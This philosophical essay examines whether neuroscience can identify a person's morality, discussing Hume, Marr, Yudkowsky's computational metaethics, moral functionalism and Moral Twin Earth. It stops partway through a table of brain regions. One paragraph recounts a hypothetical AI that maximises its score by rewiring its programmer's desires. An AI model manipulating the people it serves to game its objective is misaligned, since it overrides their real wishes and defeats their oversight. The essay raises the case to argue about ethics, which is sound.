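# Identifying human morality in the brain: describing what people value and deciding what should count

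## What it means to pick out a person's morality in the brain

The neuroscience of morality is the study of how brains produce judgements of right and wrong. May, Workman and colleagues trace the field back about thirty years in *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment*. In the 1990s researchers mostly studied people with brain damage or psychopathy. After 2000 they scanned volunteers' brains while asking them about moral dilemmas, and lately they have borrowed models of learning and reward from research on animals. This work identifies processes that run in the brain while someone judges an act, but it leaves open which of them are the person's morality and which only help or hinder it. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how to answer that question and whether science alone could answer it.

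Suppose Ruth is in the passenger seat when her friend Paul looks down at his phone, hits a cyclist and drives on. The cyclist breaks a hip. Two days later the police appeal for witnesses. Ruth thinks it over at the end of a long shift and concludes that it would be wrong to give them Paul's name.

Her brain does many things before she reaches that conclusion. It recognises Paul's face and the cyclist's, and recalls the street, the phone and the noise. It works out that Paul meant no harm but did mean to get away. It produces revulsion at the thought of the broken hip and strong loyalty to a friend of fifteen years. It estimates that calling the police would lead to a trial for Paul and perhaps some compensation for the cyclist. It also tires along the way, so the later steps get less care than the earlier ones.

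Hardly anyone would count face recognition as part of Ruth's morality, although she needed it to reach her judgement, and nobody would count her tiredness. Her recoil from harm is a good candidate. Her ability to read intentions is harder to classify, because she also uses it to play poker. People disagree about whether loyalty counts.

"Which of these is her morality?" is hard to answer partly because it combines three questions. The causal question is what produced the judgement. If Ruth would have called the police after a night's sleep, then tiredness was one of the causes. The membership question is what belongs to her morality, and someone who asks it wants to exclude tiredness and keep whatever is really hers. The authority question is what ought to count when Ruth, or a friend advising her, wants to act on her values. The answers can differ. Tiredness may have tipped the judgement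 without belonging to her morality. A man may sincerely hold that honour demands revenge, so that revenge belongs to his morality, and there may still be no good reason for him or anyone else to give it authority.

### Loyalty as a value and as a bias

Suppose a neuroscientist had a perfect record of Ruth's brain that evening and could show that she would have reported a stranger. Two people read the record and agree on everything in it. One says that Ruth values loyalty and acted on her values, while the other says that she values justice and that her attachment to Paul biased her. They disagree about what to call a fact they both accept.

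Researchers use both labels too. *Against Empathy Bias* describes the tendency to feel more for people who are close or similar as a bias. Its two online studies, with 604 participants, found a moral preference for empathy that is spread evenly. By contrast, *In a moral dilemma, choose the one you love* (2017) found that people who acted impartially came across as less moral than people who favoured those close to them. Some of its four studies used life-or-death scenarios.

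Some of the conflict disappears when the question is more specific. McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020), in *What We Owe to Family*, found that participants thought better of someone who helped a stranger than of someone who helped a relative. When the person helped the stranger *instead of* the relative, the ranking reversed. It reversed again for people in roles that require impartiality. So participants' view of partiality depended on what the person owed, and to whom. Ruth's case is hard to classify this way because she is both a friend and a witness.

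Other experiments come closer to her situation. *When Push Comes to Shove, Loyalty Trumps Justice*, an account on the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, asks readers to imagine a police officer enquiring about a smartphone that a friend has stolen. In the research, people said they would protect those close to them more than strangers, and the difference grew with the severity of the crime. The researchers also had participants think through such cases in the third person, which they suggest helped people reason from "a more objective perspective". Calling that perspective "objective" already favours the second reader of Ruth's record. A defender of loyalty could say that thinking in the third person makes people forget who they are and what they owe.

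Loyalty also involves more than leniency. Tepe and Faber's *The Relational Nature of Punishment* reports five preregistered experiments with 2,170 participants. People wanted the authorities to punish someone close to them less, but were more likely to confront and punish that person themselves. Ruth may shield Paul from the police and also refuse to speak to him for a year. A description that left this out would be inaccurate, and anyone who relied on it to call her loyalty a bias would be misjudging what her loyalty involves. Better facts would improve the description, but they would not settle whether her loyalty is a bias.

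We also can't identify a person's morality just from what she does. *What we would (but shouldn't) do for those we love* (2021) starts from the finding that people are more likely to protect someone close to them who commits a crime, and examines separately whether they think doing so is morally right. The title suggests that they don't. If Ruth protects Paul while believing that she shouldn't, her conduct is poor evidence of her moral code.

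### Two kinds of identification, two senses of "morality"

*Descriptive identification* means finding which processes produce a person's moral judgements and conduct. *Prescriptive identification* means deciding which of those processes people should treat as the person's values and give authority to. *Incidental computation* is processing that supports or disturbs moral judgement without being part of the person's morality. Ruth's tiredness is an example.

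Neuroscientists usually claim only to describe people's morality. In a note to *Where in the brain is morality?* (2011), Young and Dungan write that they address "only descriptive and not prescriptive questions" and make no normative evaluation of patients whose moral judgements differ from those of healthy people. This rule is sensible for a laboratory, but it doesn't settle which causes of a person's moral judgements belong to her morality. If all of them did, tiredness would count whenever it affected a judgement. Excluding tiredness requires a criterion, and the dispute is over whether that criterion can come from the facts or has to come from a view about what matters.

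The word "morality" adds to the confusion because it has two senses. It can mean a code that people hold (the descriptive sense) or what is right (the normative sense). *Morality* (Barrett, 2026), an encyclopaedia entry for cognitive scientists, draws roughly this distinction and adds that cognitive science has mostly studied the descriptive kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* defines the normative sense more cautiously, as a code that all rational people would put forward under specified conditions. It allows that a single person can have a morality in the descriptive sense, and suggests that this might be the content of the basic moral judgements that person is prepared to accept.

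We can tell the descriptive and normative senses of morality apart by asking what accepting an account of morality commits a person to. An anthropologist can write down a village's moral code, or Ruth's, without taking on any new duties. But anyone who accepts an account of morality in the normative sense has to regard some acts as immoral, perhaps including some she would like to perform.

Loyalty is part of what people value morally, but whether it should count is in doubt. Moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt helped to develop, counts loyalty as a domain of moral judgement alongside harm, fairness, authority and purity. As a description, this makes Ruth's loyalty to Paul part of her morality. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, who put the prevention of harm first, criticised every actual morality that puts loyalty above it. They could accept Haidt's whole list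 as a description of what people value and still say that Ruth should pick up the phone.

One could try to decide what counts as moral by asking what morality is for. Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, defines morality as a set of psychological adaptations that let otherwise selfish individuals gain from cooperation, and Haidt's definition is similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises a good objection, which is that definitions by function often describe what the theorist thinks morality *should* do, while some actual moralities do it badly or not at all. One reply is that a dysfunctional morality could still have the function of cooperation, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood. But this reply needs an account of where the function comes from when a morality does not perform it. Evolution is one possible answer, though it would be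 odd if what morality evolved to do determined what Ruth cares about. Barrett still describes the boundaries of the moral as unresolved.

### The gap between "is" and "ought"

In his *Treatise of Human Nature*, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume observed that writers on morals begin by saying what *is* and *is not*, then switch without notice to what *ought* and *ought not* to be. It seemed to him "altogether inconceivable" that the new relation could be deduced from the old ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* explains that, on the dominant twentieth-century reading, Hume meant that no conclusion about what ought to be follows validly from purely factual premises. The philosopher R. M. Hare endorsed this as "Hume's Law".

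Applied to Ruth, the forbidden step looks like this:

- Tiredness changed Ruth's judgement.
- Therefore Ruth's judgement should not count.

The conclusion follows only if we add the premise that judgements changed by tiredness should not count. Most people would accept that premise, which is why they fail to notice that it is missing, but it does not come from a brain scan. A premise about what ought to count is a *normative assumption*. The same argument about loyalty instead of tiredness would also need one, but it would be much less widely accepted.

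Hume's Law concerns arguments that draw moral conclusions from facts alone, though people often take it to rule out more. We can still describe a person's morality. "Ruth believes that she ought to protect Paul" contains an "ought", but it is a statement of fact about Ruth. Facts also still matter in moral reasoning. If Ruth already holds that dangerous drivers must be stopped, then learning that Paul has done this before gives her a reason to call.

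It also does not show that moral claims are neither true nor false. Some interpreters find that view in Hume, but others read the passage more narrowly. On one narrow reading, he denies only that strict demonstration can reach moral conclusions, and does not rule out probable arguments. On another, people need feeling to acquire the ideas of virtue and vice, but may then infer particular moral conclusions from facts, as Hume often does. The philosopher Francis Snare pointed out that the wide reading assumes that no purely factual statement is itself evaluative, an assumption Hume never argues for. Naturalists, who take right and wrong to be products of human minds and societies, will want to contest it. Even on the modest version, anyone who concludes from a brain scan that Ruth's loyalty is a mere bias still needs to supply the missing premise or argue that the description was already evaluative.

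Hume thought that moral distinctions come from sentiment, but he did not treat every feeling as a moral one, because he knew that people sympathise more with those who are near and similar to them. He held that people correct for nearness by taking up a "common point of view", in which they sympathise with everyone who has dealings with the person they are judging. From that point of view, Ruth would have to feel for the cyclist as well as for Paul. This is a psychological account of what people do. It gives Ruth a reason to discount her first feeling only if we also accept that the corrected feeling deserves more weight.

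### Marr's levels and the pocket calculator

"Process" is a vague word, and a description of Ruth's brain can be exact in different ways. In 1982, the vision scientist David Marr set out three levels of description, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines as follows. The computational level describes the problem a system solves, and why. The algorithmic level describes the procedure it uses and how it represents information. The implementational level describes the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

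At the computational level, a pocket calculator given 27 + 15 adds. Marr's own example was a cash register, and the University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* lists the rules he used to define addition at this level, such as that adding zero changes nothing and that order does not matter. At the algorithmic level, a machine could add as children do at school: 7 and 5 make 12, write 2, carry 1, and the tens come to 4. An ordinary calculator instead works in binary, adding 11011 to 1111 to get 101010, which is 42. At the implementational level, the calculator uses transistors and a battery. An abacus, which UMass Boston (2020) uses as a comparison in teaching, does the same sum with beads on rods. The same problem can be solved by several procedures, and each procedure can be carried out in several materials.

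A brain scan shows where and when the brain is active, which is a fact about implementation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry points out that nobody can interpret such facts at the computational level without a theory of what information the brain is representing. If a region is active while Ruth thinks of Paul, the scan alone does not show that the activity represents loyalty, let alone a value. Some philosophers of science object to keeping the levels apart and prefer to treat them as simplified views of a single mechanism, but they need the theory of information just as much.

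The description at the top also determines what counts as a mistake. If a failing battery makes the calculator show 41, that is an error because the calculator is supposed to add, even though its transistors still obey the laws of physics. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The non-redundant contributions of Marr's three levels of analysis*, make the general point that the computational perspective, by looking at how a mechanism functions in its wider environment, determines which computations it needs to perform "and may fail to perform". Nobody argues about what a calculator needs to do, because a manufacturer built it to add. Ruth has no manufacturer, and people dispute whether her brain has a moral problem to solve at all, in the way that a calculator has sums. If it does, one can describe the problem as weighing harm against loyalty, in which case she may have solved it, or as judging harm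 impartially, in which case loyalty led her to the wrong answer.

### The two trolley cases

Much of the evidence about moral judgement comes from two stories that philosophers devised and psychologists adopted. In the *switch* case, a runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one worker instead. In the *footbridge* case, the only way to save the five is to push a person off a bridge into the trolley's path. Each action kills one person and saves five, but May and colleagues report that most people find it acceptable to divert the trolley and unacceptable to push the person.

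Researchers call a judgement "utilitarian" if it favours the greater total welfare, here one death in place of five, and "deontological" if it fits a rule such as the rule against killing. These labels describe verdicts and reveal little about how a person reached them. A volunteer who would push may have counted lives, or may just not mind pushing people. Kahane and colleagues, whose work May and colleagues cite, found signs of such callousness behind some "utilitarian" answers, though later researchers have disputed how much it explains. As with Ruth's loyalty, people may judge the reluctance to push differently. A utilitarian may call it a bias that leads to four more deaths, while a deontologist may call it the only part of the brain's response that was correct in this case.

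## Does the brain compute morality or detect it?

Ruth's brain can be wrong about Paul only if there is a standard for a right answer, as there is for a calculator. Philosophers disagree about whether that standard comes from the brain itself, from beliefs that people share, or from moral facts that would hold regardless of what happens in anyone's brain. If it comes from Ruth's brain, a good enough study of her brain could in principle uncover it, but if it comes from outside her, the same study would only show how well she detects it.

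### Yudkowsky's two calculators

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, located the moral standard in the brain in a series of online essays. He believed that nothing beyond minds like ours makes an act right, but also that wanting something doesn't make it right. These beliefs seem to conflict. To reconcile them, he compared two calculators in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (Yudkowsky, 2008).

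When someone presses 2, + and 3 on the first calculator, it computes 2 + 3, so it should display 5, and displaying 6 would be a mistake. When someone presses the same keys on the second, it computes what it will itself display in response. The second calculator can't make a mistake, because whatever it displays is the right answer. If it displays 6, then 6 is right, and if it had displayed 7, then 7 would have been right.

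Yudkowsky thought that people resemble the calculator that adds. When Ruth wonders whether to call the police, she is asking about the cyclist, Paul and herself. She isn't trying to predict her own decision. If she were, any decision would be right as soon as she made it. Yudkowsky's version of the question begins with how to keep one's friends, and people in general, from getting hurt and how everyone can have more fun, and it includes about a thousand other things he doesn't list. On his account, "right" names whatever answers this question. The question is fixed, in the sense that a drug that made Ruth enjoy road accidents would change what she wanted but not what she now means by "right".

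According to Yudkowsky, nobody can state the whole moral question. People can ask it without being able to write it down, just as a calculator can add without containing a description of its own transistors. He allowed that arguments may change what a person values, and even which arguments she accepts, but he held that every such change has to come from the same starting point.

His parable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* gives a simpler case. Creatures called Pebblesorters want to sort pebbles into heaps of the correct size. They all agree that a heap of 91 is incorrect. Two of their countries go to war over heaps of 1,957, and the war ends when a philosopher puts a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19. The correct sizes are the prime numbers, and 1,957 is not prime because it equals 19 × 103. The Pebblesorters never state this rule, but they still argue about which heaps are correct,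 find evidence and change their minds, as Yudkowsky thinks people do about right and wrong. A human who learned the rule could predict which heaps they would approve of without gaining any reason to build one.

### How a calculation can go wrong

Yudkowsky used "computation" to mean a procedure considered apart from whatever carries it out. This is close to Marr's computational level, since Yudkowsky allowed that a hundred calculators could do the same multiplication in a hundred different ways.

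Yudkowsky used the same numbers to illustrate it. Someone sees a rectangle of pebbles, 19 along one side and 103 along the other, then goes home and works out that it contains 1,957. Someone else sees a slave being whipped and doesn't at first think that slavery is wrong. At home, she imagines herself in the slave's place and concludes that it is. Neither needed to look again, because they already had the information and only had to think it through. If people who do this separately agree more often than chance would predict, they are probably working on similar questions. Yudkowsky didn't claim that these similarities prove morality is a kind of multiplication.

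Suppose a cosmic ray hits a transistor and a calculator shows 1,959 for 19 × 103. As with the failing battery, physics alone doesn't make this an error. Yudkowsky argues that it is an error because the calculator departed from multiplication, the idealised process its user had in mind. Other calculators provide evidence about what that process yields, but they don't define it. If each of a hundred calculators had a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, no single one could serve as the standard, and a majority vote would be a good guide but not the standard either.

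On this account, if the question Ruth's brain embodies includes harm to the cyclist, and she was too tired to think about the cyclist properly, then her conclusion was wrong in the way that 1,959 was wrong. We could then exclude tiredness from her morality without first deciding what ought to count. But the calculator's user had a sum in mind, and Ruth's brain has no user to settle which question it is meant to answer.

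### Ord's one-line summary

The philosopher Toby Ord tried to summarize Yudkowsky's view as "I should X" means I would attempt to X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected this because it describes what a person would do, which makes the person too much like the calculator that predicts its own display.

Yudkowsky explained the danger with an imaginary AI instructed to do what its programmer wants. Suppose it assigns 20 points to a world with 20 units of something the programmer weakly wants, and 60 points to a world with 30 units of something he strongly wants. The AI can then score best by changing the programmer so that he strongly wants something plentiful, such as iron atoms, and supplying it. The programmer would object to this beforehand, and Yudkowsky took this objection to show that people don't judge a future good merely because they would want what it contains.

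The example works against the view that right is whatever a person ends up wanting. It works less well against Ord's sentence, because rewiring a person doesn't inform him. In the comments on *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Ord said he thought the view he had summarised was false, but he still wanted to know what the fixed question was. He imagined Mary, who values only her own pleasure but would come to value everyone's if she heard certain arguments, and asked whether her question is about her own pleasure or everyone's.

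Yudkowsky answered that Mary's question includes both her present concern and her responsiveness to arguments. In his view, "should", as people ordinarily use it, refers to what we get by extrapolating from the two, which might well be everyone's pleasure. This is much closer to Ord's summary than Yudkowsky's first reply suggested. He still differs from it by counting only legitimate changes to a person, such as learning a fact, and excluding others, such as taking a mind-altering drug.

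Ord also asked about a person who approves of her next set of values and, once she held them, would approve of a third set that she would now reject. Yudkowsky was content to call this progress, and remarked that the ancient Greeks might well be horrified by parts of modern civilisation. Extrapolating a person's values requires an *idealisation*, a description of what a process would yield if certain limits or errors were removed. Yudkowsky conceded that choosing the idealisation "is itself a moral judgment". So even on his account, finding Ruth's morality in her brain requires a normative assumption.

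### Moral functionalism

In *Moral Functionalism*, Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit look for the standard in folk morality, the theory made up of what people jointly believe about morality. They hold that moral words get their meaning from their roles in this theory, and that an act is right if it has the property that plays the "is morally right" role in it.

Folk morality consists of ordinary beliefs, most of which go unstated. In *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), Jackson sorted them into three groups. Some connect facts with moral verdicts, such as the belief that causing pain for fun is wrong. Others connect moral ideas with each other, such as a right with the duty to respect it. The rest connect moral judgements with motives, such as the belief that someone who judges an act right usually has some inclination to do it.

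To turn the theory into a definition, write it as one long sentence, M(right, wrong, fair, …), and replace each moral word with a variable:

M(x₁, x₂, x₃, …)

The next step is to look for the properties that make this sentence true. An act is right if and only if it has the property that takes the place of x₁. The philosopher David Lewis compared the method to a detective's story in which X, Y and Z plotted a murder. The detective says what each of them did, and the listeners can then find out that Plum, Peacock and Mustard fit the description. Robinson, in *Moral Functionalism, Ethical Quasi-Relativism, and the Canberra Plan*, treats Jackson's version as the leading example in ethics of the "Canberra Plan", a general programme of defining things by their roles and then looking for what fills those roles.

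People's present beliefs conflict, so Jackson used mature folk morality, the theory that folk morality would become after criticism and debate. If Ruth believes both that friends come first and that witnesses must tell the truth, mature folk morality would have to reconcile the two beliefs. Perhaps different communities would end up with different theories, in which case "right" could stand for more than one property. *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism*, an essay from the same online community as Yudkowsky's, accepts that kind of result. It compares moral disputes to the old puzzle about whether a tree makes a sound when it falls where nobody hears it. The tree does if "sound" means vibrations in the air but not if it means an experience, and no further question about sound remains once the meaning is settled.

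Yudkowsky also defines "right" by a role, but on his view one person's brain does more to determine what that role is. On Jackson and Pettit's view, Ruth's brain contains her grasp of a theory she shares with other people, which she may have learned badly. A neuroscientist looking for the standard would have to study many people, predict where their arguments would lead them, and then find which property fits the resulting theory. That property might be something like effects on human welfare, which brain scans don't measure.

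### The brain as a detector

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true and, on stronger versions of the view, that they would be true whatever anyone thought or would come to think. *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions* quotes Ord, who pointed out that 56.3 per cent of philosophers in the first PhilPapers survey accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and complained that amateurs were dismissing it too confidently. In the 2020 survey the figure was about 62 per cent. But the label also covers Jackson and Pettit, so these figures don't show how many philosophers believe in moral facts that every human could miss.

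If there are moral facts independent of the brain, the brain is at best an instrument for detecting them. An engineer who takes a smoke alarm apart can learn what sets it off, how sensitive it is and why it goes off when someone burns toast. She calls the toast a false alarm because she has other ways of finding out whether the house is on fire. A neuroscientist can similarly find the brain regions involved in people's reluctance to push someone off a footbridge, and the features of the story that trigger it. But he can't tell from the circuitry whether the reluctance is correct or a false alarm. To judge that, he needs a moral view, which he will have formed using the same kind of brain.

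The comparison with instruments suits some realists better than others. Those who think that moral facts are natural facts, for instance about welfare, can say that people detect them with their ordinary senses and reasoning. Non-naturalists deny that moral facts are part of the physical chain of causes, so on their view wrongness does not trigger a response in the brain as smoke triggers an alarm. One of them, the philosopher Richard Chappell, doubts that we should require normative properties to appear in a causal diagram before we accept that they exist. He says so in *All of RichardChappell's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his posts to the forum LessWrong. Non-naturalists do better to compare moral knowledge to mathematical knowledge, since people also seem to learn about mathematical objects that have no causal effect on them.

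Whichever version is right, a realist can accept a complete description of Ruth's morality without treating it as the standard. It would be a record of the detector's settings. On Yudkowsky's account the same description, if it included the right idealisation, would contain the standard itself. That is a much more ambitious claim, and it depends on four premises:

1. The facts about Ruth's brain settle which idealised question it embodies.
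2. Moral error is departure from that question.
3. "Right" stands for whatever answers the question.
4. Other people's questions are similar enough for them to disagree with her about what is right.

### Do the facts settle which computation a brain performs?

Chappell disputed the claim that the brain settles the question. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essays, he asked what determines which "abstract idealized dynamic" a person is referring to, and suspected that the physical facts are compatible with many answers.

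The calculator that shows 1,959 illustrates the problem. We can say that it multiplies and that a cosmic ray interfered. We can also say that it correctly computes a different function, f, where f(a, b) = a × b except that f(19, 103) = 1,959. Both descriptions fit everything the calculator did. The philosopher Saul Kripke made a similar argument about addition in 1982. He noted that whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on what its designer intended, but Ruth's brain has no designer whose intentions could settle the question.

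For Ruth, at least these descriptions fit the perfect record of her brain:

- She weighs harm to everyone equally, and both loyalty and tiredness interfered.
- She weighs harm against loyalty, and only tiredness interfered.
- She weighs whatever she has the energy to think about, and nothing interfered.

One commenter replied to Chappell that the computation is the one a person's brain performs when she tries to work out what she should do. If she doesn't mean that by "should", the commenter argued, it is hard to see how she could mean anything by it. Chappell answered that the same problem arises again, because all three descriptions fit what her brain does at such moments. Unless there are basic facts about which idealisations are correct, the choice depends on the person who makes it.

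A second commenter proposed a test. If someone has miscalculated, she will correct the mistake when others show it to her, but people who are really asking different questions will keep disagreeing. The test is useful because it predicts something we could observe. Chappell objected that a person might accept any of several corrections, depending on what she heard first, and then stick to it whatever anyone told her afterwards. He also thought the test made it impossible to be stubbornly wrong, because a man with contradictory moral beliefs who had stopped listening to arguments would count as computing his own morality perfectly. This second objection is strong against the test as stated. A defender could avoid it by asking what the man would accept if he did listen, but she would then have to say what counts as listening, which is another idealisation.

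A third reply was that physical facts never settle which model of a system is correct, yet engineers build bridges that stay up without a perfect model. But a bad model can make a bridge collapse, and nearly everyone would recognise that as a failure. By contrast, if the wrong idealisation of Ruth leads us to conclude that she should report Paul, and she does, people who think loyalty matters will call the result a failure and others will call it a success.

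Philosophers of computation have raised a more extreme version of Chappell's worry. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that every physical system carries out every computation if we are free to interpret its states as we like, so that even a wall would be running a word processor. *Computation in Context* (2024) accepts this for the sake of argument, but answers that the context usually supplies a particular way of regarding the system, and that saying the system performs one computation and not another is a substantial claim relative to that way of regarding it. This answer works for a pocket calculator, but it helps less with Ruth, because one person regards her as a friend and another as a witness, and they disagree about which way of regarding her is appropriate.

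Chappell's objection doesn't require a case as extreme as the wall. It works even if only a few sensible descriptions fit. Perhaps a better theory of abstraction would leave just one. The equations of fluid flow leave out individual molecules, but they predict changes in density and momentum using only the current density and momentum. Few ways of simplifying a fluid work so well, and there may be equally few good simplifications of a brain. But the best predictive model of Ruth would include her tiredness, because it helps to predict what she decides. To describe her morality, we would have to take the tiredness out, and predictive success gives no reason to do that. A later formal result about planners and rewards supports a similar conclusion for models of behaviour.

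Yudkowsky's concession to Ord is his best answer. He can agree that the facts don't determine the idealisation and say that Ruth's existing values do. He insisted that the process must start from values she already has, since an extrapolation that defined itself could produce anything. But we wanted the idealisation in order to find out which of her processes are her values. If we ask her whether loyalty should count, her loyalty may influence her answer. This may not be a vicious circle, since people revise some beliefs by relying on other beliefs, but it means that the search can't begin with neutral facts about her brain.

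### Calculators that all agree

The premise about error faces a different difficulty. A commenter asked Yudkowsky to imagine that 90 per cent of calculators give 1,967 for 19 × 103 because they share a flaw that adds ten to every result. Anyone can discover this flaw by counting out 103 rows of 19 pebbles, but moral questions have no obvious equivalent test.

Agreement is good evidence only when errors are independent, meaning that one error doesn't make another more likely. If a hundred calculators each have a 90 per cent chance of being right and their errors are independent, the chance that half or more are wrong is less than one in a billion billion. If all hundred share the same faulty design, they are no better than one. Human brains share a design, and people also learn their morals from each other, so wide agreement that loyalty matters could reflect a common insight or a common flaw.

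Some parts of a moral question can be settled by examining the world. Yudkowsky gave the example of a bomb with a red wire and a green wire, where the wire to cut is whichever one defuses it. Two people who disagree can settle it by examining the bomb. Similarly, Ruth can find out whether Paul has driven dangerously before. But she can't examine anything in the same way to learn how much his friendship should weigh against the cyclist's hip.

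Yudkowsky could say that there is no moral standard beyond the human question for human brains to misreport. If every brain "adds ten", then adding ten is part of what people mean by "right". A whole society can still be mistaken. People who accepted slavery could all have been wrong, if they would have rejected it after imagining themselves as slaves. But the account rules out a moral error that no human would ever recognise, however long and carefully everyone thought.

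Realists think such an error is possible, and the choice between the two views probably depends on whether one agrees with them. Critics of realism ask what it could mean for a moral claim to be true if even ideal reasoning would lead everyone to reject it. Realists can reply that there are many truths we can't discover, such as how many dinosaurs died on a particular day. But we know what it means for a dinosaur to die, even if we can't count the deaths, and it is harder to say what an undiscoverable wrong would consist of. This objection is weaker against the computational account than Chappell's is, although anyone who is sure that all of humanity could be irreparably mistaken has a reason to reject the account.

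### Moore's open question

Even if we could write out Yudkowsky's question in full, G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903) contains an argument against using it to define moral words. Someone can accept that an experience has a natural property, such as being pleasant, and still sensibly ask whether it is good. Nobody who understands the words can accept that a man is unmarried and still ask whether he is a bachelor. Moore concluded that good is not the same thing as any natural property. Applied to Yudkowsky's definition, the argument is that someone could accept that an act answers the question embodied in their brain and still sensibly ask whether it is right.

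The usual reply is that a question can stay open because the answer isn't obvious. Someone who knows what "prime" means may still wonder whether 1,957 is prime, and people wondered what water was before they learned that it is H₂O. Since Yudkowsky thinks the moral question is too complicated for anyone to state, he should expect any short description of it to leave people in doubt. *The Meaning of Right*, another of his 2008 essays, adds a reason the doubt might persist. It separates thinking about what is right from thinking about how the brain labels things right, and a person who moves from one to the other may feel that something is missing.

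This defeats Moore's argument as a proof, but it doesn't resolve all of the worry behind it. Ruth could read the complete formula, understand it, and still ask whether she should follow it. Yudkowsky would ask what she means by "should". If she means the formula, she has answered her own question, and if some further consideration troubles her, the formula was incomplete. This response is coherent, but it lets him treat every doubt as a sign that the formula is incomplete, so it is hard to see what could count against his view.

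Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher at the City University of New York, thought Yudkowsky's argument assumed an answer. Yudkowsky's later essay *By Which It May Be Judged* claims that no change to the physical world could make it right to slaughter babies, and that moral judgement is a matter of logic "all the way down". Pigliucci (2013), in *LessWrong on morality and logic*, replied that logic needs axioms, and that neither logic nor physics shows that life and consciousness are better than paperclips. He argued that the axioms come from the biology of conscious, social animals.

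Yudkowsky's essay uses axioms differently. It describes three people who come across a pie at the same moment in a place nobody owns. One of them wants all of it, but a fair division gives each a third. Yudkowsky argues that the link between fairness and equal division needs no justification, because it specifies what the conversation is about, just as "0, 1, 2, …" specifies that a conversation is about numbers. The two positions are partly compatible, since biology can explain why humans care about fairness and not paperclips. They differ on what would have been true if humans had evolved to approve of killing babies. Yudkowsky holds that killing babies would still have been wrong, and that those people would have used the word "right" for something else.

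### Moral Twin Earth

That answer depends on distinguishing what a word refers to from what made it refer to that thing. As Chappell reconstructs the theory, a person's idealised desires fix what "right" refers to, but the word then refers to the things she desires, not to her desiring them. Similarly, "water" came to refer to H₂O because H₂O was in the rivers, and our word still refers to H₂O when we talk about an imaginary planet whose rivers hold something else. Philosophers call a word that keeps its reference in this way a rigid designator. Yudkowsky doubted that the term described his view, and Chappell replied that he had misunderstood the term.

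Putnam had used such a planet, Twin Earth, to make the point about water in the 1970s. Its people speak something very like English, but the clear liquid they call "water" has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. If a visitor from Earth says "water is H₂O" and a local says "water is not H₂O", they aren't contradicting each other, because they are talking about different liquids.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons adapted the story in papers such as *New Wave Moral Realism Meets Moral Twin Earth* (1991). They argued against the view that "good" and "right" refer to whichever natural properties regulate people's use of the words. In their version, those properties matter to a theory about good consequences on Earth, but to a theory about duties on Moral Twin Earth. The difference arises partly because the inhabitants of Moral Twin Earth feel guilt more readily than we do, and sympathy less readily.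 Like us, they use "right" to decide what to do and to criticise people who do otherwise.

Suppose a visitor from Earth says that it is right to push one man off the footbridge to save five, and a local says that it isn't. If "right" worked like "water", the two would mean different things by it and would not be disagreeing. Horgan and Timmons thought it obvious that the visitor and the local do disagree. In 2009 they raised the same objection to Jackson's functionalism, on which two planets with different mature folk moralities could attach different properties to the word. The objection also applies to Yudkowsky's theory, which implies that people whose brains embody different questions mean different things by "right".

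He accepts that implication for the Pebblesorters, where it seems harmless because what they call "correct" is what we call "prime", and nobody needs to argue. It is harder to accept for people who blame, apologise and keep promises as we do. Some philosophers reply that the visitor and the local can be in conflict without contradicting each other, because one plans to push the man and the other plans to stop her. Janice Dowell questioned the evidence in 2016, arguing that our intuitions about what words mean in an invented language are weak evidence, since we don't speak it. Both replies weaken the objection, but the first gives up the natural thought that either the visitor or the local is mistaken.

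Chappell thought the problem arises even between two humans. In his example, Bob opposes abortion, Jane supports it, and no further information would change either mind. He said Yudkowsky's theory wrongly implies that they don't really disagree. His opponents replied that Bob and Jane may be wrong about their own deepest values, since nobody has perfect insight into them. They also argued that humans share so much evolved psychology that most of their moral disputes are probably about a common question.

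Neuroscientists could help test that second answer by comparing how the processes behind moral judgement work in different people. But similar brain activity wouldn't be enough to confirm it, because two people could use the same processes and give loyalty different weights. In the comments, Chappell had asked what distinguishes two people who mean different things from two who mean the same thing, one of whom has miscalculated. If Ruth puts Paul first and her sister would put the cyclist first, we couldn't tell from their scans alone whether they mean different things or one of them has miscalculated.

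## Brain-imaging evidence on whether morality has its own machinery

A process is *domain-specific* if people use it for only one kind of problem, and *domain-general* if they use it for many kinds. Some theorists have argued that the brain has a domain-specific "moral organ". If Ruth had one, a neuroscientist looking for her morality could set aside everything she also uses to play poker or plan a holiday, and study what remained. Brain imaging has mostly found regions that people also use for other tasks, but it hasn't ruled out some moral specialisation.

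The usual method is functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. Because the whole brain is always active, researchers compare two tasks. They might ask volunteers whether one statement describes something wrong and whether another is grammatical, then look for regions that were more active during the moral question. The result depends as much on the comparison question as on the moral one. In *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation*, Zhu, Grueschow and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier comparisons contradict each other. Some found more activity for moral than for factual or grammatical judgements in the medial and lateral prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction, while others found less in the same regions.

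### The regions and what else they do

Three regions come up often in this research. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) lies low in the front of the brain, at the midline. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (dlPFC) lies higher and to the side, and the temporoparietal junction (TPJ) lies above and behind each ear. The table lists these and five other regions. The functions it gives come mainly from *Neural Correlates of Moral Judgment in Dilemma Versus Non‐Dilemma Contexts* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) and *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* (Decety, Cohen and Cao, 2025).

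| Region | Location | Other work that researchers link it with |
|---|---|---|
| vmPFC | Front, low in the middle | Valuing food, money and praise; guilt, shame and compassion |
| Orbitofrontal cortex | Front, just above the eyes | Predicting how good an outcome will be |
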